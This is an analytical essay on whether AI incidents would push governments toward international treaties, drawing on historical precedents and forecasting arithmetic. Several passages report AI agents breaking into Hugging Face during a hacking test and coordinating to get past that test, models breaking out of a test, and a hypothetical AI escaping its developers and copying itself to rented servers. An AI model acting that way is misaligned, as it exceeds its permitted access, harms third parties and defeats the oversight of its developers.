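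This defense makes the argument less relevant to forecasting a treaty, because governments could sign a substantive agreement that does far too little to satisfy Soares or Bensinger. So an incident might make an agreement much more likely even if both are right that it wouldn't make the world safe.

The analogy is also imperfect, because nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, so governments had no clear proof that this research had killed anyone. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even a small chance of a laboratory leak should have been enough to justify a ban. That is a reasonable view of what governments should have done, but it doesn't show how they would react to a disaster that everyone agreed AI had caused.

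Yudkowsky and Soares are also less categorical than Soares was in 2022. They think a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if officials who already want a ban are ready to use the disaster to get it. They compare this to the American invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, but they gave American officials who already wanted to overthrow its government an excuse.

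They also report that by August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though there was still almost no global coordination. So five years after the pandemic began, there was no international agreement. If AI follows the same path, the workshop's 30% for domestic limits would be a poor guide to the odds of a treaty.

Experts' expectations seem to depend on the kind of incident. In the conditional-trees study, one possible warning shot was AI systems doing something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. Experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't. Aldred found this surprising, since a warning shot might also frighten governments into reducing the danger. Avital Morris, one of the researchers on the McCaslin and colleagues study, replied that only four to six experts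 had answered and that they may have doubted this particular event would provoke a useful reaction. A similar group thought that escalating incidents with many deaths or great damage would lower the risk of catastrophe, mostly because society would respond.

### Which incidents would lead to restraint

A higher death toll doesn't guarantee a stronger response. COVID caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Whether people feel the disruption in their own lives may matter more. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. Drivers panic-bought fuel and the White House stepped in, although the attackers never reached the pipeline's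 controls. A more sophisticated attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it.

An incident can also be too severe to help. A terrible pandemic might take up all of a government's attention while AI companies carried on. People may also get used to harm that builds up slowly. Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting change in policy.

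Governments would also have to agree that AI was to blame. With a pandemic this could be impossible, because a virus designed with AI might look like a natural one. The company whose model helped design it might have deleted the relevant conversations, or might prefer to hide them. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI. When hackers broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, how quickly they changed their code showed that they were using AI. A US–China agreement would still need both governments to accept the evidence, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American company's account.

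Experts also have to recognize the warning. The campaigner Holly Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that several earlier warnings failed because even specialists disagreed about what was happening. Elmore took ChatGPT itself as a warning, but only after years of thinking about what a talking computer would mean. On this view, public education before an incident matters more than the incident. The July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, by OpenAI's own agents, was easier to attribute than those earlier warnings.

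It also matters whose system caused the harm. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario where an AI system escapes its developers, copies itself onto rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Other countries help to delete every copy. The United States and China both see the attack as an early sign of worse to come, and they agree to restrict the size of new training runs. Scher and Thiergart consider this scenario plausible, but it isn't their main prediction. They don't specify which country built the system, and nobody ordered the attack, so neither government has an obvious enemy to punish.

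If Chinese hackers used AI to shut down American power stations, the public would probably blame China rather than AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* makes this point about any rival's attack on vital infrastructure, which would most likely come during a wider crisis. In the CFR survey, 53% of respondents thought a US–China conflict would make AI governance more fragmented. An incident that started such a conflict could therefore lower the odds of an agreement.

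A small experiment suggests that reactions to a rival's AI could be mixed. For *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group estimated the chances of US–China cooperation over the next 100 years. About half first read a scenario in which China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI, and decided, as US president, whether to attack. Of these, 38% authorized the strike. Yet the group's average estimates of cooperation were higher than those of the people who hadn't read the scenario, at 28% versus 23% for mutual inspections of AI laboratories and 19% versus 13% for a robust joint pause.

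Each group had about 21 people, so a few unusual answers could account for much of this result. The readers had also learned nothing new about what governments would do, so imagining a crisis may by itself make cooperation seem more likely. That is a reason for caution about conditional forecasts.

Even a severe incident with an agreed cause could persuade governments to build AI faster. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States spent more on science and had tripled the budget of its National Science Foundation by 1959. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to argue for building faster after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus. The companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system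 for defending against pandemics.

This problem is especially serious for cyberattacks, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered one of the most likely sources of a major harm event. Such attacks are relatively easy to trace to AI, but the natural response is to buy more AI for defense. After disrupting a largely automated hacking campaign in 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made its model useful to attackers also made it crucial to defenders. That argument would become less convincing if attacks kept disrupting daily life despite the new defenses.

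More than 60% of the CFR respondents thought a serious accident would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. This could happen if governments took over their leading companies and raced each other, or if they agreed to keep everyone else out. In the same survey, 43% expected a binding treaty to have the same effect.

Governments can also respond to danger by keeping a technology from foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A similar order after an incident might reduce the immediate danger, but it would give Beijing a stronger reason to build its own capable models.

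## Have disasters led to treaties in the past?

Disasters have sometimes led to treaties within months, but the fastest of those treaties required fairly little of the governments that signed them. After other disasters, governments took years to agree or never did. Some important treaties came about without a disaster.

| Event | What followed | Time taken | What governments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
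| Sinking of the *Titanic*, April 1912 | First convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 months | Lifeboats for everyone, constant radio watch, an ice patrol |
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | 10 months to the proposal | Nothing, because the plan failed |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline, June 1963 | 8 months | A direct line between Washington and Moscow |
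| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 months | No nuclear tests except underground |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | A duty to report accidents and a system for requesting help |
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years | Cooperation on future pandemics, with the hardest issue left for later |

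### The quick agreements

The Cuban missile crisis is the closest of these cases to a US–China agreement on AI, because it involved two rivals who each had good reason to fear the other. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

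During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The hotline, a teleprinter link, solved this problem. It was useful and cheap but didn't restrict anybody's weapons, so its AI counterpart would be a channel for communicating about incidents rather than a substantive agreement.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the main obstacle was inspection. Seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union suspected they would be spies. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a draft that left out underground tests. Each side could detect tests in the air,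 under water or in space from outside the other's territory, so inspectors wouldn't be needed. The Soviet Union rejected the draft, but in July 1963 it accepted much the same terms after ten days of talks in Moscow.

The crisis probably changed what the two governments were willing to sign, but they didn't have to write the text from scratch. The treaty also did little to slow the arms race. Both countries moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. An AI treaty would be harder to check from a distance, because satellites can detect a large data center but not what its chips are computing.

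Governments moved even faster after Chernobyl. When the Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Moscow admitted nothing for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, adopted one convention on reporting accidents that could affect other countries and another on helping after an accident. The agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, following the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but governments had kept them voluntary. In the summer of 1986, experts turned them into draft treaties in about four weeks.

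Neither convention covers how to build or run a reactor. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants followed in 1994, eight years after the explosion. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties for unsafe plants.

The *Titanic* convention was more demanding, requiring shipping companies to carry enough lifeboats for everyone on board and to keep someone listening to the radio at all hours. But the costs were modest for an industry that had just lost its most famous ship, and no country feared that safer liners would leave it weaker than its rivals. The convention never took effect in its original form because the First World War broke out six months after the signing. A revised version came into force in 1933.

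### The slow ones

After Hiroshima, the United States proposed a far more ambitious agreement. The Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority, starting with uranium mining. Inspectors would have had wide access, and no country could have used its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only once this system was working.

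The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It was also building its own, and had little reason to accept a freeze while only the United States knew how to make them. A UN commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the test ban came almost exactly eighteen years after Hiroshima.

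Hiroshima is an imperfect guide to an AI disaster because it was a deliberate wartime attack, not an accident. But the dispute over who gives up what first could easily return. If American companies were ahead when an incident happened, Beijing might see a freeze as a way to preserve their lead.

COVID-19 shows that governments can take years to agree on a treaty even after a disaster that hurt nearly all of them. More than twenty national leaders called for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, and formal negotiations began the next year. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after the United States had pulled out of the talks. The agreement doesn't let the World Health Organization order lockdowns or vaccinations. Governments also left the main bargain, over how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to an annex that they still had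 to negotiate. No country could sign the agreement until governments adopted the annex.

SARS, an earlier epidemic, had led to binding rules more quickly. It killed fewer than 800 people in 2003, and in 2005 governments adopted new International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report outbreaks of international concern. Officials had started revising the old regulations in 1995, so SARS sped up work on an existing text. The pandemic negotiators had to write most of their text during and after the disaster.

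Political scientists call sudden, rare and harmful events like these *focusing events*. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* explains how they can expose a policy failure, mobilize people to fix it and open a "window of opportunity". The idea owes much to the American political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods mostly develop separately, and that policy changes when somebody brings them together. On this view, a disaster supplies the problem and perhaps the mood, but usually not the solution. The 1962 draft and the IAEA's guidelines were solutions that diplomats could use at once.

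Outsiders have done some of this drafting for AI. MIRI, for example, has published a full treaty text. But the United States and Britain proposed the 1962 draft themselves, and no government has put forward anything comparable on AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper comparing AI governance with past arms control, finds no consensus and little willingness to coordinate, and identifies the lack of red lines as the main gap. It also describes how attention faded after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Two years later, Britain and the United States had renamed the safety institutes they set up around that time, and many attendees thought the next big summit, in Paris, was closer to a trade show.

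Fear might make up for some of this. Finke argues that because people believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, they accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 that would otherwise have seemed too expensive or intrusive. That is plausible, but the Cuban missile crisis may not have caused this fear. One of Finke's examples of it is Kennedy's warning to the United Nations that war could put an end to mankind, which he gave in 1961, a year before the crisis.

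Inspections under the 1968 treaty also fell mainly on countries that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. In a substantive AI agreement, the United States and China would themselves be inspected, so the 1968 treaty is weaker evidence of their willingness than it first seems.

### Treaties without a disaster

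No disaster prompted the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and gave one another the right to inspect any station at any time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons. The nearest thing to a disaster before that convention was a 1968 accident in which nerve gas from an American army test site killed thousands of sheep in Utah.

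The main powers gave up little by joining these treaties. Nobody had serious military plans for Antarctica. A bomb in orbit was harder to aim and control than a missile on the ground. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons program, which it could do because the treaty had no inspections. AI is different because the US and Chinese governments both expect it to be enormously valuable.

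The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually limit weapons that they valued. In 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, they capped long-range missiles and missile defenses. In 1987 they abolished an entire category of missiles. That was four years after a tense autumn in which a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, but the public learned of the false alarm only in the 1990s. The treaties that restrained the superpowers most were therefore not quick responses to public disasters, and years of diplomacy and better relations probably mattered more.

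A treaty can also follow a discovery. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but didn't limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months after that report, in September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the main CFCs by half by the end of the 1990s.

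No deaths could be tied to the ozone hole on any particular day. Its discovery provided new evidence of danger, but scientists hadn't yet proved that CFCs had caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole had little influence on the talks. If he was right, the Montreal Protocol owes less to the discovery than to the older theory that CFCs deplete ozone, the framework already in place and the prospect of substitutes for CFCs. Public alarm about the hole may still have helped to win domestic support for the treaty.

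The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for governments limiting AI before a catastrophe. It restricted a profitable industry, and governments tightened it within three years as the science became clearer. But a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. Frontier AI has no substitute that would give governments the same economic and military benefits without the danger.

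A scheduled summit sometimes prompts governments to act without a disaster, because it gives officials a deadline. In 2012, governments used the twentieth anniversary of the major 1992 environmental conference in Rio de Janeiro to change how the United Nations handles environmental policy.

### Counting the disasters that led nowhere

The *Titanic* and Chernobyl appear in discussions of treaties because treaties followed them. Using only such cases to predict whether a disaster will lead to a treaty introduces selection bias. The obvious remedy is to also look at similar disasters that didn't lead to treaties.

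In 1904 a fire on the steamer *General Slocum* killed about 1,000 people in New York's East River. American officials tightened ship inspections, but no international convention followed. In 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. Switzerland proposed changing the 1994 nuclear safety treaty so that older plants would have to meet newer standards as far as possible. In 2015 governments instead adopted a declaration with no legal force.

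The *Titanic* led to a treaty and the *General Slocum* did not, which must be partly because of fame and partly because of geography. The *Titanic* was a British ship carrying many Americans across the open ocean, so no country could fix the rules for such voyages alone. The *General Slocum* sailed in New York's harbor, which the United States could regulate by itself. Fallout from Chernobyl, like the dangers of ocean travel, affected countries that couldn't set the safety rules alone, since they had no say over Soviet reactors. Fukushima also released radioactive material beyond Japan, but much less of it reached other countries, and a set of nuclear safety treaties already existed.

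Governments also respond only to disasters they know about. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The accident showed that the Biological Weapons Convention was failing, but because the cause was hidden, it did nothing to strengthen the treaty at the time.

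Most lists of precedents start from treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), for example, reviews international agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Finke surveys the exit clauses of eight treaties and treaty systems. Starting from treaties is a sensible way to learn how agreements work, but not to estimate how often disasters lead to them.

Starting from treaties and looking back for disasters also makes coincidence look like cause. Suppose that disasters serious enough to mention in a treaty's history happen at random, once every five years on average, and have no effect on treaties. The chance of at least one in the two years before a signing would be 1 − e^(−2/5), or 33%, so about a third of treaties would look like quick responses to disasters. If smaller events counted too, and the average were one every two years, the figure would be 63%.

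Chernobyl still played a part in the two conventions that followed it. They deal with exactly what went wrong in April 1986, and their drafters said so. The link is less clear for the test ban, because diplomats had been working on it for years and might have finished it anyway.

A better method starts with the disasters. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, used data on more than two decades of crises outside the European Union to study which ones reached the agenda of the European Council, where the leaders of its member countries meet. Only some did, and the choice depended on both humanitarian concerns and the leaders' geopolitical interests. Man-made incidents were more likely to reach the agenda.

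The last finding is mildly encouraging for AI, where any incident would be man-made. But Alexandrova measured only whether leaders discussed a crisis, and most discussions don't end in a treaty. Nobody has a comparable count for treaties, so there is no reliable historical figure for P(agreement | disaster). A percentage calculated from the cases in this section could rise or fall with the addition of a few more, depending on which were chosen.

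### The break-in of July 2026

In the most recent case, in July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for researchers around the world. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and attributed it to two of its models (Sherman, 2026).

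The incident was bigger than it first appeared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to work out how to get past the test.

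One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). The attack killed nobody, so it isn't a catastrophe, but it comes close to how people had imagined an early loss of control. Governments also had an independent account of its cause within about five weeks, much sooner than for most disasters.

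American companies and officials took several steps over the following months, but the evidence that the disaster caused them is mixed in most cases.

The first was an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. In Kingdon's terms, they wanted a solution ready before they needed it.

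The break-in may have persuaded more people to sign. But the letter is about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, not hacking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in what AI could do. The idea came more than a month before the break-in. Anthropic had asked in early June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

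Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and left with a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. SiliconANGLE linked the meeting to the recent incidents. Lawmakers had called for a "kill-switch" under government control the week before, and within days of that call Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test.

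Some kind of review framework would very likely have appeared in August even without the break-in. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the order of 2 June gave federal agencies 60 days to do their part. That deadline fell on 1 August, three days before the meeting. The government had also been restricting individual models before the break-in. Two Anthropic models had been suspended, and Fortune reported that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities.

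In September the heads of the leading companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, went further and said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) traces this to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned about the threat to humanity. The break-in may have influenced Altman more directly, since on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, he had already spoken of discussing the "need" to slow AI.

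Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that can improve itself, which Amodei compared to Cold War limits on missiles. The speed limit would clearly count as a substantive agreement, but the ban on uses probably wouldn't, since it needn't limit or monitor development. If the historical pattern holds, an incident would make the ban on uses much more likely but the speed limit only slightly more likely.

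### From the White House accord to the December deadlines

The accord of 29 September is the most plausible example of a response to the incidents. Six companies, including OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start".

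The September text had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House published deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its technical controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

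The stated purpose of the new controls suggests that the break-ins did influence their content. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is close to a description of what happened in July. The two Chernobyl conventions likewise addressed the kind of accident that had just happened.

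The speed is comparable too. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, about half the time between Chernobyl and the conventions that followed it. But the conventions legally bound governments, while the accord is a set of promises by companies to supervise themselves. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI, so some people clearly considered the official response too weak.

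No such agreement has followed. The main diplomatic step between Washington and Beijing, an official dialogue on AI, can't have been a reaction to the break-in, because the two presidents agreed to it in May, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from Tsinghua University's CISS. At most, the incidents gave the two sides something urgent to discuss. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that the incidents made the timing of the talks critical.

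The break-in was also more like the *General Slocum* than the *Titanic*, because an American company's models attacked another American company and the US government could respond alone. China wasn't harmed and, if anything, helped, since Sherman noted that a Chinese open-source model had provided a defense. If American agents broke into a Chinese bank, it would be a much harder test of the two governments' willingness to cooperate, and could lead to a treaty or a serious confrontation.

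### Did the forecasts move?

On 26 July, five days after OpenAI's announcement, 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of either in 2026. June's order evidently hadn't settled the question, and one user listed a "watered down" order as a reason to expect a "no". Forecasters thus knew about the break-in and still thought a binding federal response was unlikely that year. The September accord is consistent with their judgment, since it is neither a law nor an executive order. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether the forecast rose or fell after the announcement.

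There is even less evidence about a treaty. The 9% and 5% forecasts of US–China limits on AI both date from June, before the break-in, and the latest available Metaculus odds for a treaty that "controls or monitors" development are from 2025. We therefore can't tell from them whether the break-in changed anyone's mind.

Even a complete series might not show much. Suppose forecasters in June thought there was a 70% chance of an incident at least this serious before 2029. News of one could then have raised their 9% forecast for an agreement to at most 0.09 / 0.70, or about 13%, because of the ceiling on conditional forecasts. A rise of one or two percentage points is more realistic, since the Antarctic and ozone treaties show that governments can agree without a disaster. A few new forecasters joining the question could also cause a change of that size.

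## Do forecasters assume that agreement comes only after a disaster?

Forecasters mostly do not assume this, unless "disaster" includes events as small as a hacking scandal. Participants in the 2023 workshop thought small disasters were so likely that almost any agreement would have come with one. If "disaster" means serious loss of life, the newest expert forecasts imply that most domestic restrictions on AI would come without one, while the forecasts of a US–China agreement are consistent with it coming with or without one. Forecasters who explain their reasoning tend to say that governments must first become frightened, and a disaster is only one thing that could frighten them.

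### What the workshop's figures imply

The workshop's forecasts were 80% for a moderate catastrophe by 2030 and 16% for a US–China transparency treaty. Given those figures, a forecaster who thought the treaty impossible without a catastrophe would put it at 20% if one happened, while a forecaster who thought catastrophes made no difference would put it at 16%. They would disagree more about futures without a catastrophe, where the first would say 0% and the second 16%, but Aldred doesn't report a forecast for that case.

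The share of treaties that come with a catastrophe is no better a guide to whether catastrophes make treaties more likely. Because 80% of all futures have a catastrophe, 80% of treaties would come with one even if catastrophes had no effect on the odds of a treaty. The share would be 92% if a catastrophe tripled those odds, and still 67% if it halved them.

Some of those catastrophes would come after the treaty. If catastrophes happen at random at a steady rate and have no effect on diplomacy, and a treaty is equally likely to come at any time before the deadline, about half of treaties would follow a catastrophe by coincidence (1 − 0.8/ln 5 ≈ 50%).

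The forecast for US limits on training compute by 2025 looks more useful, since participants gave 30% if a moderate catastrophe happened first, "versus 10%". But the share of limits that come with a catastrophe also depends on how likely a catastrophe was before 2025, and the workshop's report leaves that out. Call it *p*. If the 10% is the chance of limits without a catastrophe, the share is

0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

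If the 10% is the overall chance, the share is 0.3*p*/0.1, or simply 3*p*.

| Chance of a catastrophe before 2025 (*p*) | Share of limits with a catastrophe, if 10% means "without one" | Share, if 10% is the overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One in three | 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | Impossible |

These entries are illustrations that no participant endorsed. The last one is impossible because a 50% chance of a catastrophe and a 30% chance of limits after one would make the overall chance at least 15%.

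If the risk were steady over time, the 80% forecast for 2030 would put *p* at roughly one in three by the start of 2025. Participants probably expected the danger to grow as AI improved, which would make *p* lower. On the first reading, which fits the workshop's design better, at least about 40% of compute limits would then come without a catastrophe, even though participants thought such a warning shot would help a lot.

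### How the definition changes the answer

To count as a moderate catastrophe, an event had to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official. Forecasters who assumed such a catastrophe were therefore also assuming that at least one major government was worried, and some of the rise from 10% to 30% may come from that worry.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar complaint in a comment that a reader quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was discussing Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Sydney alarmed some people, but others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could easily patch. If only events that alarm people count as warning shots, agreements follow warning shots almost by definition.

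The break-in at Hugging Face shows how low the workshop set the bar for a moderate catastrophe. If a break-in without deaths counts as a disaster, one sentence of concern from a cabinet member would have made this one a moderate catastrophe. The White House was monitoring the incident two days after OpenAI's announcement (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), and in August OpenAI called it a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

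Stricter definitions give very different results. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 16% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2031. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an AI calamity within ten years at 9.7%, combining six forecasts that ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster, who took a calamity to mean a million deaths, reached 40% by combining a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Samotsvety also cited a 25% forecast on Metaculus for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032.

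If a disaster has probability *p* and makes an agreement *r* times as likely, the share of agreements that come with a disaster is *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *p*). This share is more than half when *r* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*.

| What counts as a disaster | Chance | Share of agreements with one, if it triples the odds | Multiplier at which half of agreements come with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate catastrophe by 2030 | 80% | 92% | 0.25 |
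| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion by 2032 | 25% | 50% | 3 |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion by 2031 | 16% | 36% | 5 |
| AI calamity within ten years | 9.7% | 24% | 9 |
| More than a tenth of humanity killed by 2030 | 2% | 6% | 49 |

The table gives 1,000 deaths higher odds than 50, probably because different groups made these forecasts between 2023 and 2026. The last column still shows how much depends on the wording. Half of all agreements would come with a moderate catastrophe even if such a catastrophe cut the odds of an agreement by three-quarters, but a calamity would have to multiply the odds by nine for half of all agreements to come with one.

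For domestic rules, the institute's panel as a whole clearly didn't assume that governments would wait for 50 deaths. Its median forecasts were a 50% chance of an American, British or EU restriction on an AI release by 2030 and a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. Even if every future with a major harm event also had a restriction, those futures would account for only 16 of the 50 percentage points. The other 34, or about two-thirds, would have to come from futures without a major harm event. The two medians come from separate questions, so no single expert necessarily holds both views.

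The same arithmetic doesn't show whether forecasters expect a US–China agreement only after a disaster. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance of an agreement before 2029 that limits frontier AI. That is less than the 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, so such an event could happen in every future with an agreement or in none of them.

### What forecasters think would frighten governments

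In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), Oliver Guest, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, described a *risk awareness moment* as the point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. Guest thought it about 90% likely that a strict US–China agreement on AI training would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely that it would need one among the general public.

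Guest chose the term "risk awareness moment" partly to avoid assuming that a disaster must come first. An AI system's failure, a speech by an influential person or a new book could all cause such a moment. Guest also remembered reading that the film *Armageddon* had increased concern about asteroids, but hadn't checked this. If disasters caused half of all risk awareness moments, the 90% would imply only about a 45% chance that a strict agreement depends on a disaster.

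The 90% also applies only to an agreement that bans risky training runs and requires on-site inspections. Guest thought governments might accept weaker versions because of concerns they already have, such as geopolitical competition. Only one of the two governments would need to be afraid, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

The workshop's own story about a pause is similar. "The Pause Perdures", one of its four scenarios for 2030, is a world where people have decided not to build anything much more capable than GPT-4. The outline attributes this decision to "both expert consensus and some minor AI-related disasters". The experts and forecasters assigned to the scenario then wrote a concrete story of how this might happen.

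In 2026, terrorists use a language model to build an automated blackmail system. It breaks into email accounts and security cameras to find compromising material on politicians in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Japan, and fakes more with audio and video that almost nobody can distinguish from real recordings. Many politicians resign, several kill themselves and one is assassinated. An Interpol team uncovers the campaign, the news covers little else, and governments start working toward a pause.

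The United States then leads the push for a treaty banning training runs that use more than about 10^28 computing operations in total. China resists at first, but joins to keep its access to AI chips. Governments require that they be able to track AI chips and shut them down remotely.

This disaster kills very few people, but it is politically powerful because it threatens the people who would have to approve a treaty, in both countries at once. It doesn't persuade Beijing by itself; China is also offered access to chips. In the story, that access is worth a great deal because export controls have left China at least five years behind. In June 2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be about two months on each of three measures. With a gap that small, the same offer would probably be much less persuasive.

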